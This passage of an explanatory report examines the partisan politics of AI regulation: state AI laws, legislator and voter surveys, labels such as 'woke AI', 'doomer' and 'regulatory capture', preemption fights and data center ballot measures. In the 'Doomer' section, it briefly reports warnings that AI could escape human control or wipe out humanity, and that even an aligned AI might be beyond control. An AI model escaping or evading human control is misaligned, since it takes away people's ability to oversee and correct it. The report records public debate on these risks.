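| Colorado, 2022 | Paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools | Divided |

The Idaho bill's Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, at first wanted the bill to require proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents in committee denied that there was racial bias to fix, and a witness for the state's criminal defense lawyers said the existing bail system was the real injustice. The bill barely got out of committee. Chaney then dropped the bias requirement but kept the transparency requirement. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union had also reminded legislators of a lawsuit over the state's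 use of algorithms in Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. That interested some of the bill's opponents because it turned a dispute about criminal justice into one about government use of technology. The final vote was unanimous.

Chaney also had help from the American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurers and helped draft the bill. Courts use risk software to release people without bail, so the insurers had a commercial reason to want the software regulated. Jacobson and colleagues found that established businesses threatened by AI could persuade Republicans to support regulation, while AI developers at the time were poorly organized and left most of the lobbying to their customers.

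In Colorado's 2021 debate over an insurance bill, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups, and no academic testified. The next year, six academics testified for the facial recognition bill, and a representative of the state's police chiefs also favored a pause. Some Republicans who had attacked the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill, although its pause on purchases was a much stronger measure than the insurance bill's reporting duty.

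Sponsors kept Republican votes by stressing privacy and transparency, choosing light requirements, involving academics and avoiding areas the parties had already fought over. This became harder as AI became tied to disputes over race and policing, developers learned to lobby, and legislators moved from notice requirements to stricter rules. Some of the early agreement may have been shallow. In Illinois, Democratic representative Mary Flowers worried that a notice requirement would do little about discrimination and would give employers cover to use the software. Democrats could vote for such a requirement as a first step, while Republicans could support it in the hope that no further rules would follow.

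All of these bills became law, so they cannot show that partisan triggers stop bills from passing. Colorado's insurance bill passed without Republican votes because Democrats controlled the legislature. The cases are better evidence of which votes a sponsor loses and what a sponsor gives up to keep votes. They also can't isolate the effect of any one trigger, since Colorado's two bills differed in subject, witnesses and opponents.

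### What officials told researchers

In December 2021 Jacobson and colleagues emailed all 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states completed the survey, a response rate of just under 2%. About 73% said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, including 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans, and 65% wanted to start regulating immediately. The parties disagreed about how to regulate, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans favoring formal government regulation. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

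The large gaps between the parties are more reliable than the apparent agreement. With roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the margin of error on any difference between them is as much as 18 points. The 29-point gap over formal regulation is well outside that margin, but the gap over social and ethical risks is only 6 points, so the real difference could be 20 points or zero. The legislators who responded to the emailed survey were probably more interested in AI policy than those who did not. Republicans were 65% of the sample but 54% of all legislators, and nobody from California or Texas took part.

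In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) report a larger survey of 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

| "AI should be regulated by the government" | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| All | 56% | 74% |

The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16. However, the researchers surveyed different people in each wave, and they found no statistically significant difference between the parties' rates of change or change in support for any particular policy. In both years, Republicans were less favorable to audits of hiring software, rules on AI in sentencing and parole, and requirements that AI systems be safe and fair. Yet the parties held similar views about most of AI's likely effects. As in the state legislatures,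 officials who agreed that AI was risky disagreed about what government should do.

### Speeches in 33 parliaments

Legislators in other countries have also divided over AI, though along slightly different lines. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Juliana Chueri and Petter Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches given between January 2023 and April 2026 and used a language model to find the 5,317 that connected AI with work. The model also classified whether the speaker treated AI as a threat or an opportunity and what response they proposed. A human coder checked 538 speeches and found that the model had identified the relevant ones with about 98% accuracy.

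Enablement and investment, such as support for companies that adopt AI, made up 55.2% of the responses that speakers mentioned. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation for workers, including unemployment benefits and basic income, 2.3%. Earlier research on automation predicted that technological disruption would create demands for compensation. Chueri and Törnberg expected compensation to be less prominent than the other responses because AI's effects on jobs are still unsettled. They suggest that AI may not yet have left enough people worse off to create those demands.

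| Party family | View of AI's effect on work | Favored response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat, in about nine of ten speeches with a clear view | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | Threat, less consistently | Evenly split between regulation and enablement |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Enablement |
| Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives | Mostly opportunity | Enablement |
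| Radical right | Mostly opportunity | Enablement |

Workers at risk of automation are more likely than others to vote for radical right parties, yet these parties' members of parliament talk about AI much as mainstream conservatives do. They tend to discuss national strength and the danger of falling behind, subjects their parties already knew how to campaign on. Politicians who reuse their party's existing frames don't need a new position on AI.

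The study also found a gap between governing and opposition parties, but party family mattered more. Ministers of any ideology have a reason to call AI an opportunity, because they have to answer for growth and public services.

These results concern AI and work, and they do not carry over easily to other AI rules. Copyright and the protection of creative industries was the largest topic within regulation and restriction, making up 36% of it. A speaker who wanted to protect musicians counted as favoring regulation, regardless of their views on testing advanced models.

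### "Safety"

While legislators were dividing over bills, national politicians were labeling the people who wanted rules. "Safety" was at first a respectable label. Biden's Commerce Department announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during an international AI safety summit in Britain that both the United States and China attended. At a follow-up summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety.

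When the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, Lutnick promised in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that its standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute's guidelines had been voluntary, but Lutnick's worry had some basis, since courts and customers can come to expect companies to follow a voluntary federal standard.

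Observers disagreed about whether the new name meant anything. FedScoop judged that the body's main role was largely unchanged, while Carvao (2025) called the change a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competitiveness. Both were partly right. CAISI kept testing models, but the department also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, a task better suited to a trade office than a safety body.

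Britain's Labour government had dropped the word "safety" four months before Republicans did, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on crime and national security rather than on bias or free speech.

### "Woke AI"

Conservatives began calling chatbots "woke" soon after ChatGPT appeared, when users found that it would praise some politicians and refuse to praise others. Their best evidence came in February 2024, when Google's Gemini, asked for pictures of America's founders or of German soldiers in the Second World War, showed people of several races. Google apologized and suspended the feature. In their platform that summer, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which they accused of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The order's stated aims did include equity and civil rights, along with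 security testing and much else.

In July 2025 Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directs agencies to buy only language models that meet standards for truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. People who use the label "woke AI" argue that companies make a model less accurate when they adjust its answers to avoid offending or excluding anyone, and that government shouldn't pay for that. Critics reply that no model is neutral, and that officials who decide which answers count as ideological can impose their own ideology.

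The administration applied the same reasoning to state laws. Its December 2025 order against them singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the administration said might force models to give false answers to avoid treating groups differently. The label "woke" at least fits the subject of Colorado's law, but it fits New York's RAISE Act badly, because that law is concerned with disasters such as AI-assisted biological weapons and hardly mentions discrimination. Calling both laws woke moves the New York law into a policy area where the parties already disagree, which is also a form of subsystem shopping, in this case by opponents who want conflict.

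### "Doomer"

A doomer is someone who expects catastrophe. In 2023, investors and founders who wanted faster progress were using the word for people who warned that AI could escape human control or wipe out humanity. It spread that November, when OpenAI's board briefly fired Sam Altman. People who use the word often compare AI to nuclear power, where they think exaggerated fear deprived the world of a useful technology. In August 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that the doomers had wrongly predicted that one model would race ahead of the others and improve itself beyond control. He said that several companies were level and progress was gradual.

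That argument has weakened since, because some warnings now come from people who build the technology, who are harder to dismiss as cranks. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful models. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman warned that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond control if it went "vastly beyond our understanding".

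The word never separated the parties very well. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a Senate bill to make developers submit advanced models for government evaluation. By the following autumn, Republican officials usually complained about panic. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes Sacks saying, "I think this is becoming a panic." *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio wrote to Anthropic's Dario Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Democrats Curi interviewed were at least as hostile, for other reasons. Representative Ro Khanna of California said that nobody could trust billionaires to make decisions about safety, and Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wanted his party to campaign against the industry's political money.

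### "Regulatory capture"

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's leading companies shape the rules that govern it, so that the rules protect them instead of the public. Sacks accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, saying it was using fear to bring about state laws that hurt startups. He has repeated the charge in most of his arguments with the company since.

The latest dispute came after Amodei published a second set of proposals on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argued that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He wanted Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the labs, and to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. He also wanted the government to be able to block training or releases. Sacks replied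 that these rules would impose fixed costs that big labs could absorb but makers of small custom models could not.

To illustrate his point, suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August, so it would spend less than 0.02% of its revenue on compliance. A startup with sales of $20 million would spend half of its revenue.

Amodei's answer, from an earlier round of the argument, is to exempt startups. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. How well a bill does this depends on its wording. In October Sacks attacked a draft bill by Anthropic that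 covered models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold as Sanders's stock tax. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but that the threshold would cover most of Silicon Valley as computing grew cheaper.

A minimum revenue would settle the dispute over the threshold, but Sacks also objects to any approval agency, which he compares to the DMV, the state offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses. He expects that American companies would have to wait for permission to release models while Chinese companies would not, and he thinks AI is too powerful for only a few to control. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product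 liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker. Lawsuits work better for ordinary defects than for catastrophes, because no company could pay for a large enough disaster. Kahn responds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, though he concedes that chains probably find the rules easier to follow than small owners do.

Writers on the left make the same accusation but want nearly the opposite remedy. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to go public. On the right, the Washington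 Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* also linked Amodei's warnings to his financial interest. Listeners therefore cannot tell from the charge which party a speaker belongs to, or even whether the speaker wants more rules or fewer.

A company can gain from a rule that the public also needs, so its motive for supporting the rule does not settle whether the rule is good. Finding out requires looking at whom the rule exempts and what it prevents.

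Some of the suspicion comes from Anthropic's own actions. Curi reports that the company's draft bill would have blocked state AI laws, although it had broadly opposed blocking them, and that one of its policy officials later backed away from parts of the bill. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), a post in the conservative *National Review*, described a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic, though OpenAI's founders had called for shared limits on the same day. VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay in September, only a voluntary accord that the labs signed at the White House. Congress seldom passes technology laws that quickly, so the lack of a law is weak evidence about the effect of Sacks's label.

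### Laws in Republican and Democratic states

In 2026, legislatures were almost equally likely to pass some kind of AI law whichever party fully controlled them. A comparison of the laws five states have enacted since 2024 shows where they differ in content as well as vocabulary.

| Subject | Texas and Utah | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| The most capable models | No equivalent law | All three make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois adds yearly outside audits |
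| Discrimination | Texas bans AI that someone builds or uses with intent to discriminate unlawfully | Illinois bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, intended or not |
| Mental health chatbots | Utah makes them disclose that they are AI, and restricts advertising and the sale of users' data | Illinois bans AI from providing therapy |
| Disclosure | Utah requires some businesses, and Texas its government agencies, to tell people when they are dealing with AI | California requires companion chatbots to do so when users might be misled |

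The states' disclosure laws differ mainly in whom they cover, while their laws on therapy and discrimination cover the same subjects but differ in strength. The governors of Illinois and Texas could both truthfully say that they had banned discrimination by AI. But if a company's hiring software unintentionally rejects women twice as often as equally qualified men, the company may have broken Illinois law, whereas Texas law requires intent, which an unequal result alone does not prove.

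State AI laws also differ in vocabulary. The Texas law forbids AI designed solely to infringe rights under the U.S. Constitution, and both Texas and Utah cite innovation as the reason for letting companies try out products under relaxed rules. California's law uses the term "catastrophic risk", which it defines partly as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Yet the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force has been working on its own process for reporting AI incidents, and California already requires such reporting.

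The widest difference is over laws on the most capable models, but these laws had some Republican support at first. New York's Senate passed the RAISE Act 58 to 1 in June 2025, with most Republicans in favor. The Texas law started out much closer to Colorado's. Its Republican sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, first proposed duties of care and impact assessments for "high-risk" systems, then cut most of them after businesses and conservative groups objected.

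In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, proposed a bill to require developers of the most capable AI models to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and to protect employees who reported dangers. The bill was close to California's law, although Republicans dominate Utah. The White House told Utah's Senate leaders that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which did not pass.

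## Public support for AI rules, state laws and data center limits

Voters are much less divided over AI than legislators are, at least when pollsters describe a rule without saying who proposed it. These polls cannot predict what people will think once party leaders take sides, but they show how much people agreed beforehand, and on which subjects.

### Rules without a sponsor

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports a University of Pennsylvania survey of 1,330 adult citizens conducted in February and March 2026. In the survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said it had done about the right amount and 8% said too much. Democrats were the most likely to say "too little" (77%), followed by independents (72%) and Republicans (53%), though the Republican figure is too close to half to be sure of a majority. Even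 among people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43% said the government had done too little.

Agreement of this kind might vanish once people hear what rules would cost. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation checks for this by giving respondents a briefing and arguments from both sides. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the program's survey of 1,202 adults. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, such as the harm to innovation, and between 77% and 84% found the arguments for it convincing. Afterwards, 79% wanted AI programs that make important decisions about people to pass a government test before use, 78% supported government audits of programs already in use, and 74% wanted companies to disclose how they had trained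 such programs.

Support for the test was 84% among Republicans and 81% among Democrats. The overall figure was lower than either, so support among independents must have been well below both, probably between 60% and 70%. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the briefing compared the approach to the government's testing of new drugs, which is familiar and widely accepted, and this may have raised support a little. The question also concerned software that decides on things like loans, jobs and medical care, whereas most of the argument in Washington is about the largest general-purpose models.

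*National AI Toplines*, from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, reports that 86% of 2,257 likely voters surveyed in November 2025 wanted developers to meet minimum national safety standards before releasing a new model, while 7% would let developers decide for themselves whether a model was safe. Few people would defend the second option. Who may stop a release is a harder question, and many of Verasight's respondents were unsure even who should have the final say on safety.

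A sponsor with the opposite leaning found similar support. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with America's technological lead over China, surveyed the public with Gallup in 2025. In that survey, 80% wanted the government to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, according to *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026), a digest by Public Citizen, a consumer group that favors regulation.

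A September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers, with little difference between the parties.

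The gap between the parties depends on the kind of question.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making AI should pass a government test (Program for Public Consultation) | 81% | 84% | 3 |
| Developers should meet safety standards before release (Demand Progress) | 87% | 82% | 5 |
| The government should keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (Public Citizen) | 88% | 79% | 9 |
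| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The government has done too little (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 77% | 53% | 24 |

The partisan gap is under 10 points on questions about what the rules should be and over 20 on questions about how things are going. Because a Republican was president in 2026, a question about what "the government" has done can bring Trump to mind without naming him, and some of the 24-point gap may reflect opinions of him.

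Sample quality could explain part of the difference, because the Maryland survey and the Demand Progress poll recruited people from online panels, whose members may agree more readily with whatever they read. But a Fox News poll, which a Democratic and a Republican firm ran together using a sample from voter rolls, also found a small gap between the parties on a question about priorities. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

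Republicans also seem to exempt AI from their usual view of regulation. In the Demand Progress poll, 61% of them worried that the government would regulate business too much, and 25% that it would not regulate business enough. On AI, 62% worried about too little regulation and 24% about too much. However, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* describes focus groups from the summer of 2026 in which conservatives were warier of "more regulation" as an idea than of particular measures, such as an emergency "kill switch" or mandatory incident reports. The research aimed to find persuasive messages for safety rules, and the firm does not state who paid for it.

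### How trust changed sides

The parties differ far more over whom to trust with AI. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to doubt that the government could regulate it. By February 2026, Democrats were more likely to doubt this, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*.

| Little or no confidence in | Party | 2024 | 2026 |
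|---|---|---|---|
| The U.S. government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| | Democrats | 59% | 65% |

In a CBS News poll, most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure the proper use of AI, while Republicans were divided.

A change of president could lower voters' trust in the government without changing their view of AI rules, because wanting a law and trusting the people who would enforce it are separate judgments. Suppose a Democratic voter thinks a testing law would be worth +4 to the country if officials ran it well and −1 if they ran it badly. In 2024 she puts the chance of good enforcement at 70%, so the law is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.5. In 2026 she puts it at 30%, so the law is worth 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5. Because that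 value is still positive, she tells a pollster that she supports the law, even though she has lost most of her trust in the government.

The result is different for a power that could do serious damage if misused, such as an official's power to block a company's model. If she values misuse at −4, the power's worth to her falls from +1.6 to −1.6, and she changes her answer. Support for fixed duties, such as publishing safety plans, should therefore survive a change of president better than support for powers that depend on an official's judgment.

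The limited evidence from the Maryland surveys fits this account. Support for testing decision-making programs was 81% in March 2024 and 79% in the summer of 2025, after the presidency had changed hands. Support for audits went from 77% to 78%. But national totals can stay the same while the parties shift in opposite directions. Pew found that doubts about AI companies stood at 59% in both years, although Republicans had become more trusting and Democrats less. The same could have happened to support for testing, but neither party had turned against it by 2025, when 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats were in favor.

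Some liberals in the Engagious groups liked the proposed measures but worried that companies would ignore them or that officials would enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

Trump's support for the industry is a likely reason why trust in companies also moved. The change of president does not directly explain it, since the companies had the same owners as before. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* reports on an annual Harris survey of the reputations of America's most visible brands, in which OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened.

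Anthropic doesn't fit that explanation well. If voters simply followed their party's leaders, Democrats should have liked the company far more than Republicans did, because Trump had attacked it as "woke". But its partisan gap was 1 point. The dispute may have been too recent to affect the survey, or too few people may have heard about it. Anthropic ranked 15th overall and OpenAI 68th.

Partisan differences reappear when a question involves an issue the parties already disagree about. In Fox News' May poll, voters split 51% to 49% between coordinating AI rules with other countries and acting independently. About six in ten Democrats preferred to coordinate, and six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone. The parties were divided over international cooperation long before they were divided over AI. Wording also matters. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, which did not offer "acting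 independently" as a choice, more Republicans supported than opposed shared safety standards with other countries.

Neither party has yet won most voters' trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on the issue and 21% trusted Republicans more, while 39% trusted neither. The Associated Press reporters Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own party on AI. Still, answers split along party lines when a question names politicians. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, and 73% of Democrats but 8% of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the survey's eight subjects. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

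Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that in June 2026, Republican voters were evenly split over whether big government or big technology companies were the greater threat to the country's future. Among all voters, 52% named the companies and 47% named government, compared with 35% and 58% in 2019. An opponent who calls an AI rule "big government" is therefore appealing to a fear that, for about half of Republicans, is weaker than their fear of technology companies.

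### Ideology in seven countries

The United States has only two large parties, and a gap between them could come from ideology, party loyalty or views of the current president. Surveys in several countries can help separate these explanations. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation. The average was 5.28 overall and 5.40 in the United States, and country averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

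The survey placed people on a scale from left to right using three questions, about income equality, public or private ownership, and the government's responsibility for its citizens. Their answers did not predict support for AI regulation. This is surprising, since people who favor private ownership and small government might be expected to want fewer rules. Trust in government did not predict support either, which fits the example of the Democratic voter. Support was higher among people who saw AI as a risk, knew more about it, or were older, richer or better educated.

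The researchers had also predicted that people on the left would favor having governments, rather than technology firms, write the rules more strongly than people on the right would. They found no such difference. Ideology also did not affect whether people preferred safety to innovation.

The result is limited as evidence about American politics. It pools all seven countries, so a link in one country could disappear in the average, especially if it ran the other way elsewhere. The scale measures economic ideology but not party loyalty, which party cues act on. The statement "AI requires regulation" is also very general and names neither a law nor a sponsor. The survey therefore suggests that regulating AI does not by itself offend people on the right, but it does not show how they react when a politician they dislike proposes it. American respondents showed no clear preference between national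 and international rules, and Fox News found the same before it broke down the answers by party.

### The attempts to preempt state laws

Congress has repeatedly considered blocking state AI laws, and support for doing so does not split neatly along party lines. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money to satisfy the rules for budget bills.

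The decisive opposition to the ban on state AI laws came from Republicans. Seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz that included exceptions for such laws. She then decided that the exceptions were too weak and moved to delete the whole provision. On July 1 the Senate agreed 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it.

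That vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Once Blackburn had withdrawn, the provision was going to lose, and even Cruz voted against it. Almost no senator wanted to defend the ban on the record, but that doesn't mean all 99 who voted against it disliked it.

Supporters of preempting state AI laws tried again in November. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes Republicans looking for a bill to carry the language. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, considered the annual defense bill, which few members are willing to vote against. Sematech had received its funding through the defense bill in 1987. This time the public and many Republicans noticed, and leaders left preemption out of the bill.

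Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025, threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband money, but it could not cancel a state law. Under the Constitution, overriding a state law requires an act of Congress or action by an agency that Congress has given that power, and the order only instructed government lawyers. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this argument within days.

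Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how the administration has since looked for a legal basis to override state AI laws. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's could be invalid where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The commission enforces a ban on deceiving consumers, so if Colorado's law forced models to give false answers, as the administration had argued, a company could not obey both the law and the ban. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

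No court had ruled on that theory by the end of November, but Colorado had already weakened its law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the original, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with one based on notices to consumers. The lawsuits were at most one reason for the change, because debate over the law had gone on for years before they were filed.

Meanwhile Congress was working on a narrower bill. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would have preempted some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On July 23 they and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national rules for developers of the most advanced models. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to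 set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists audits, incident reports and risk assessments among the bill's requirements. In exchange, the bill would stop states from putting new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set conditions for their own purchases.

On November 19, Trahan proposed reversing this bargain through "floor preemption", under which a federal law sets a minimum and states may go further. If Congress required an outside audit every two years, a state could still require one every year under a floor, whereas the bill as introduced would bar it from adding its own audit requirement. Democrats take over the House in January, which strengthens Trahan's position, but Trump would still have to sign the bill, and a floor would leave in place the strict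 laws that his order attacks.

As of December 2026, no federal statute preempts state AI laws in general. A Republican Congress and a president who wanted preemption failed to enact it in two years. Their main argument was that differing state laws create a "patchwork", but some Republican governors and senators still opposed preemption.

### What polls on preemption asked

Nearly all polls taken during the preemption fight show voters siding with the states, but the sponsors of the best-known polls also sided with the states. The conservative Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption, commissioned YouGov to ask whether Congress should use a military spending bill to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence". It reports that 57% of voters were opposed, 19% in favor and 24% unsure. Trump voters opposed it by 43% to 25%, and Harris voters by 70% to 14%.

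The question named no politician, but its wording still leaned against the proposal. "Block" sounds harsh, a military bill is an odd place for an AI rule, and respondents weren't told about the burden of 50 different laws. The institute announced majorities "across parties", though 43% of Trump voters is only a plurality.

Demand Progress, on the left, asked about preemption several times in the same survey. Its polling firm is not named in the published results.

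| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Parties named |
|---|---|---|---|
| May states make their own AI laws? | 57% yes, 30% no | 47% yes, 41% no | None |
| Should a ban on state rules go into the defense bill? | 65% no, 16% yes | 32% no, 44% yes | Republicans for, Democrats against |
| May states add to a federal minimum? | 61% yes, 24% no | 38% yes, 46% no | None |

Republicans sided with the states by 6 points when the question named no party, but against them by 12 when it said that Republicans wanted the ban and Democrats did not. Democrats' support for the states grew from 27 points to 49. Party cues would be expected to produce these shifts, but Demand Progress did not randomly assign the wordings, and the question that named the parties also gave each side's argument, including one about national security. Republicans also preferred a single national standard in the last question,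 which named nobody, though they had already read several questions that did.

Five questions mentioned Trump, and only Democrats were asked them. In one, 70% wanted their leaders to oppose the bill and 15% wanted them to support it. That result is useful to a group trying to keep Democratic leaders from compromising, but it cannot show whether Trump's sponsorship wins over Republicans.

Toscano and Stone (2026) used a better design in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, also for the Institute for Family Studies. They surveyed almost 6,200 people, mostly in six states, and randomly varied a candidate's party and position on AI. Respondents said whether the position would make them more or less likely to support the candidate. Making AI companies liable for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates among both Trump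 and Harris voters in the 17 states where Trump had done best, but it did not hurt them in less Republican states.

If this is right, preemption is riskiest for Republicans where only a primary can remove them, which might help explain the Senate vote. But the evidence is fairly weak, because Toscano and Stone compared the three groups of states after noticing that Republicans in their six chosen states differed from Republicans elsewhere, and because people are poor judges of what would change their vote. Toscano and Stone also concluded that "absolutely no pro-AI positions" win votes, although in their data Republicans in the least Republican states favored candidates who supported preemption.

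The same survey asked people to judge statements about AI without naming the speakers, which kept loyalty to them out of the answers. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo's call for developers to "cultivate moral discernment", 44% with Senator Josh Hawley's attack on AI as a threat to working people, 35% with David Sacks's call to cut red tape, and 32% with the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that AI may be the best thing civilization has created. Because no one saw the statements with names attached, the survey did not measure how much the names would have changed the answers. Moral discernment is also easier to agree with than most proposals an investor might make.

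People can oppose a ban on state laws and still want the federal government to lead on AI. When Annenberg asked which level of government should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government. Voters may accept national rules but distrust a proposal that removes the states' rules first. A federal minimum standard that states could exceed would suit such voters better than the ban that the Senate rejected.

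### Data centers as a test case

Limits on data centers have reached the public through a national proposal with famous sponsors and dozens of local proposals without them. Sanders called for a national pause on new AI data centers in December 2025 and then introduced a moratorium bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York. Both are democratic socialists, and their sponsorship would be a strong cue to Republican voters about which side to take.

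Yet most voters in both parties oppose data centers near their homes. In Fox News' June poll, 67% of voters opposed having one in their area and 32% were in favor. Roughly 70% or more of Democrats were opposed, as were somewhat under 60% of Republicans. Annenberg found lower figures, 49% opposed and 21% in favor, because it let people say they were neutral, and 30% did. Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed, close to the Fox News result.

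Costs seem to matter more to the public than anything about AI itself. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a poll in which only 12% would support a data center that raised monthly energy prices by $50. Asked for their biggest concern, 29% chose higher electricity costs, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses.

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to the CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, found that voters favored limits in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them. In the other 13, a "no" vote was presumably a vote against development. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where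 voters defeated a proposal to require reviews of certain developments, including data centers.

The approved measures included 17 full or partial bans.

| State | Full bans | Partial bans |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 3 | 8 |
| Kansas | 0 | 3 |
| Florida | 1 | 0 |
| California | 1 | 0 |
| Maine | 0 | 1 |

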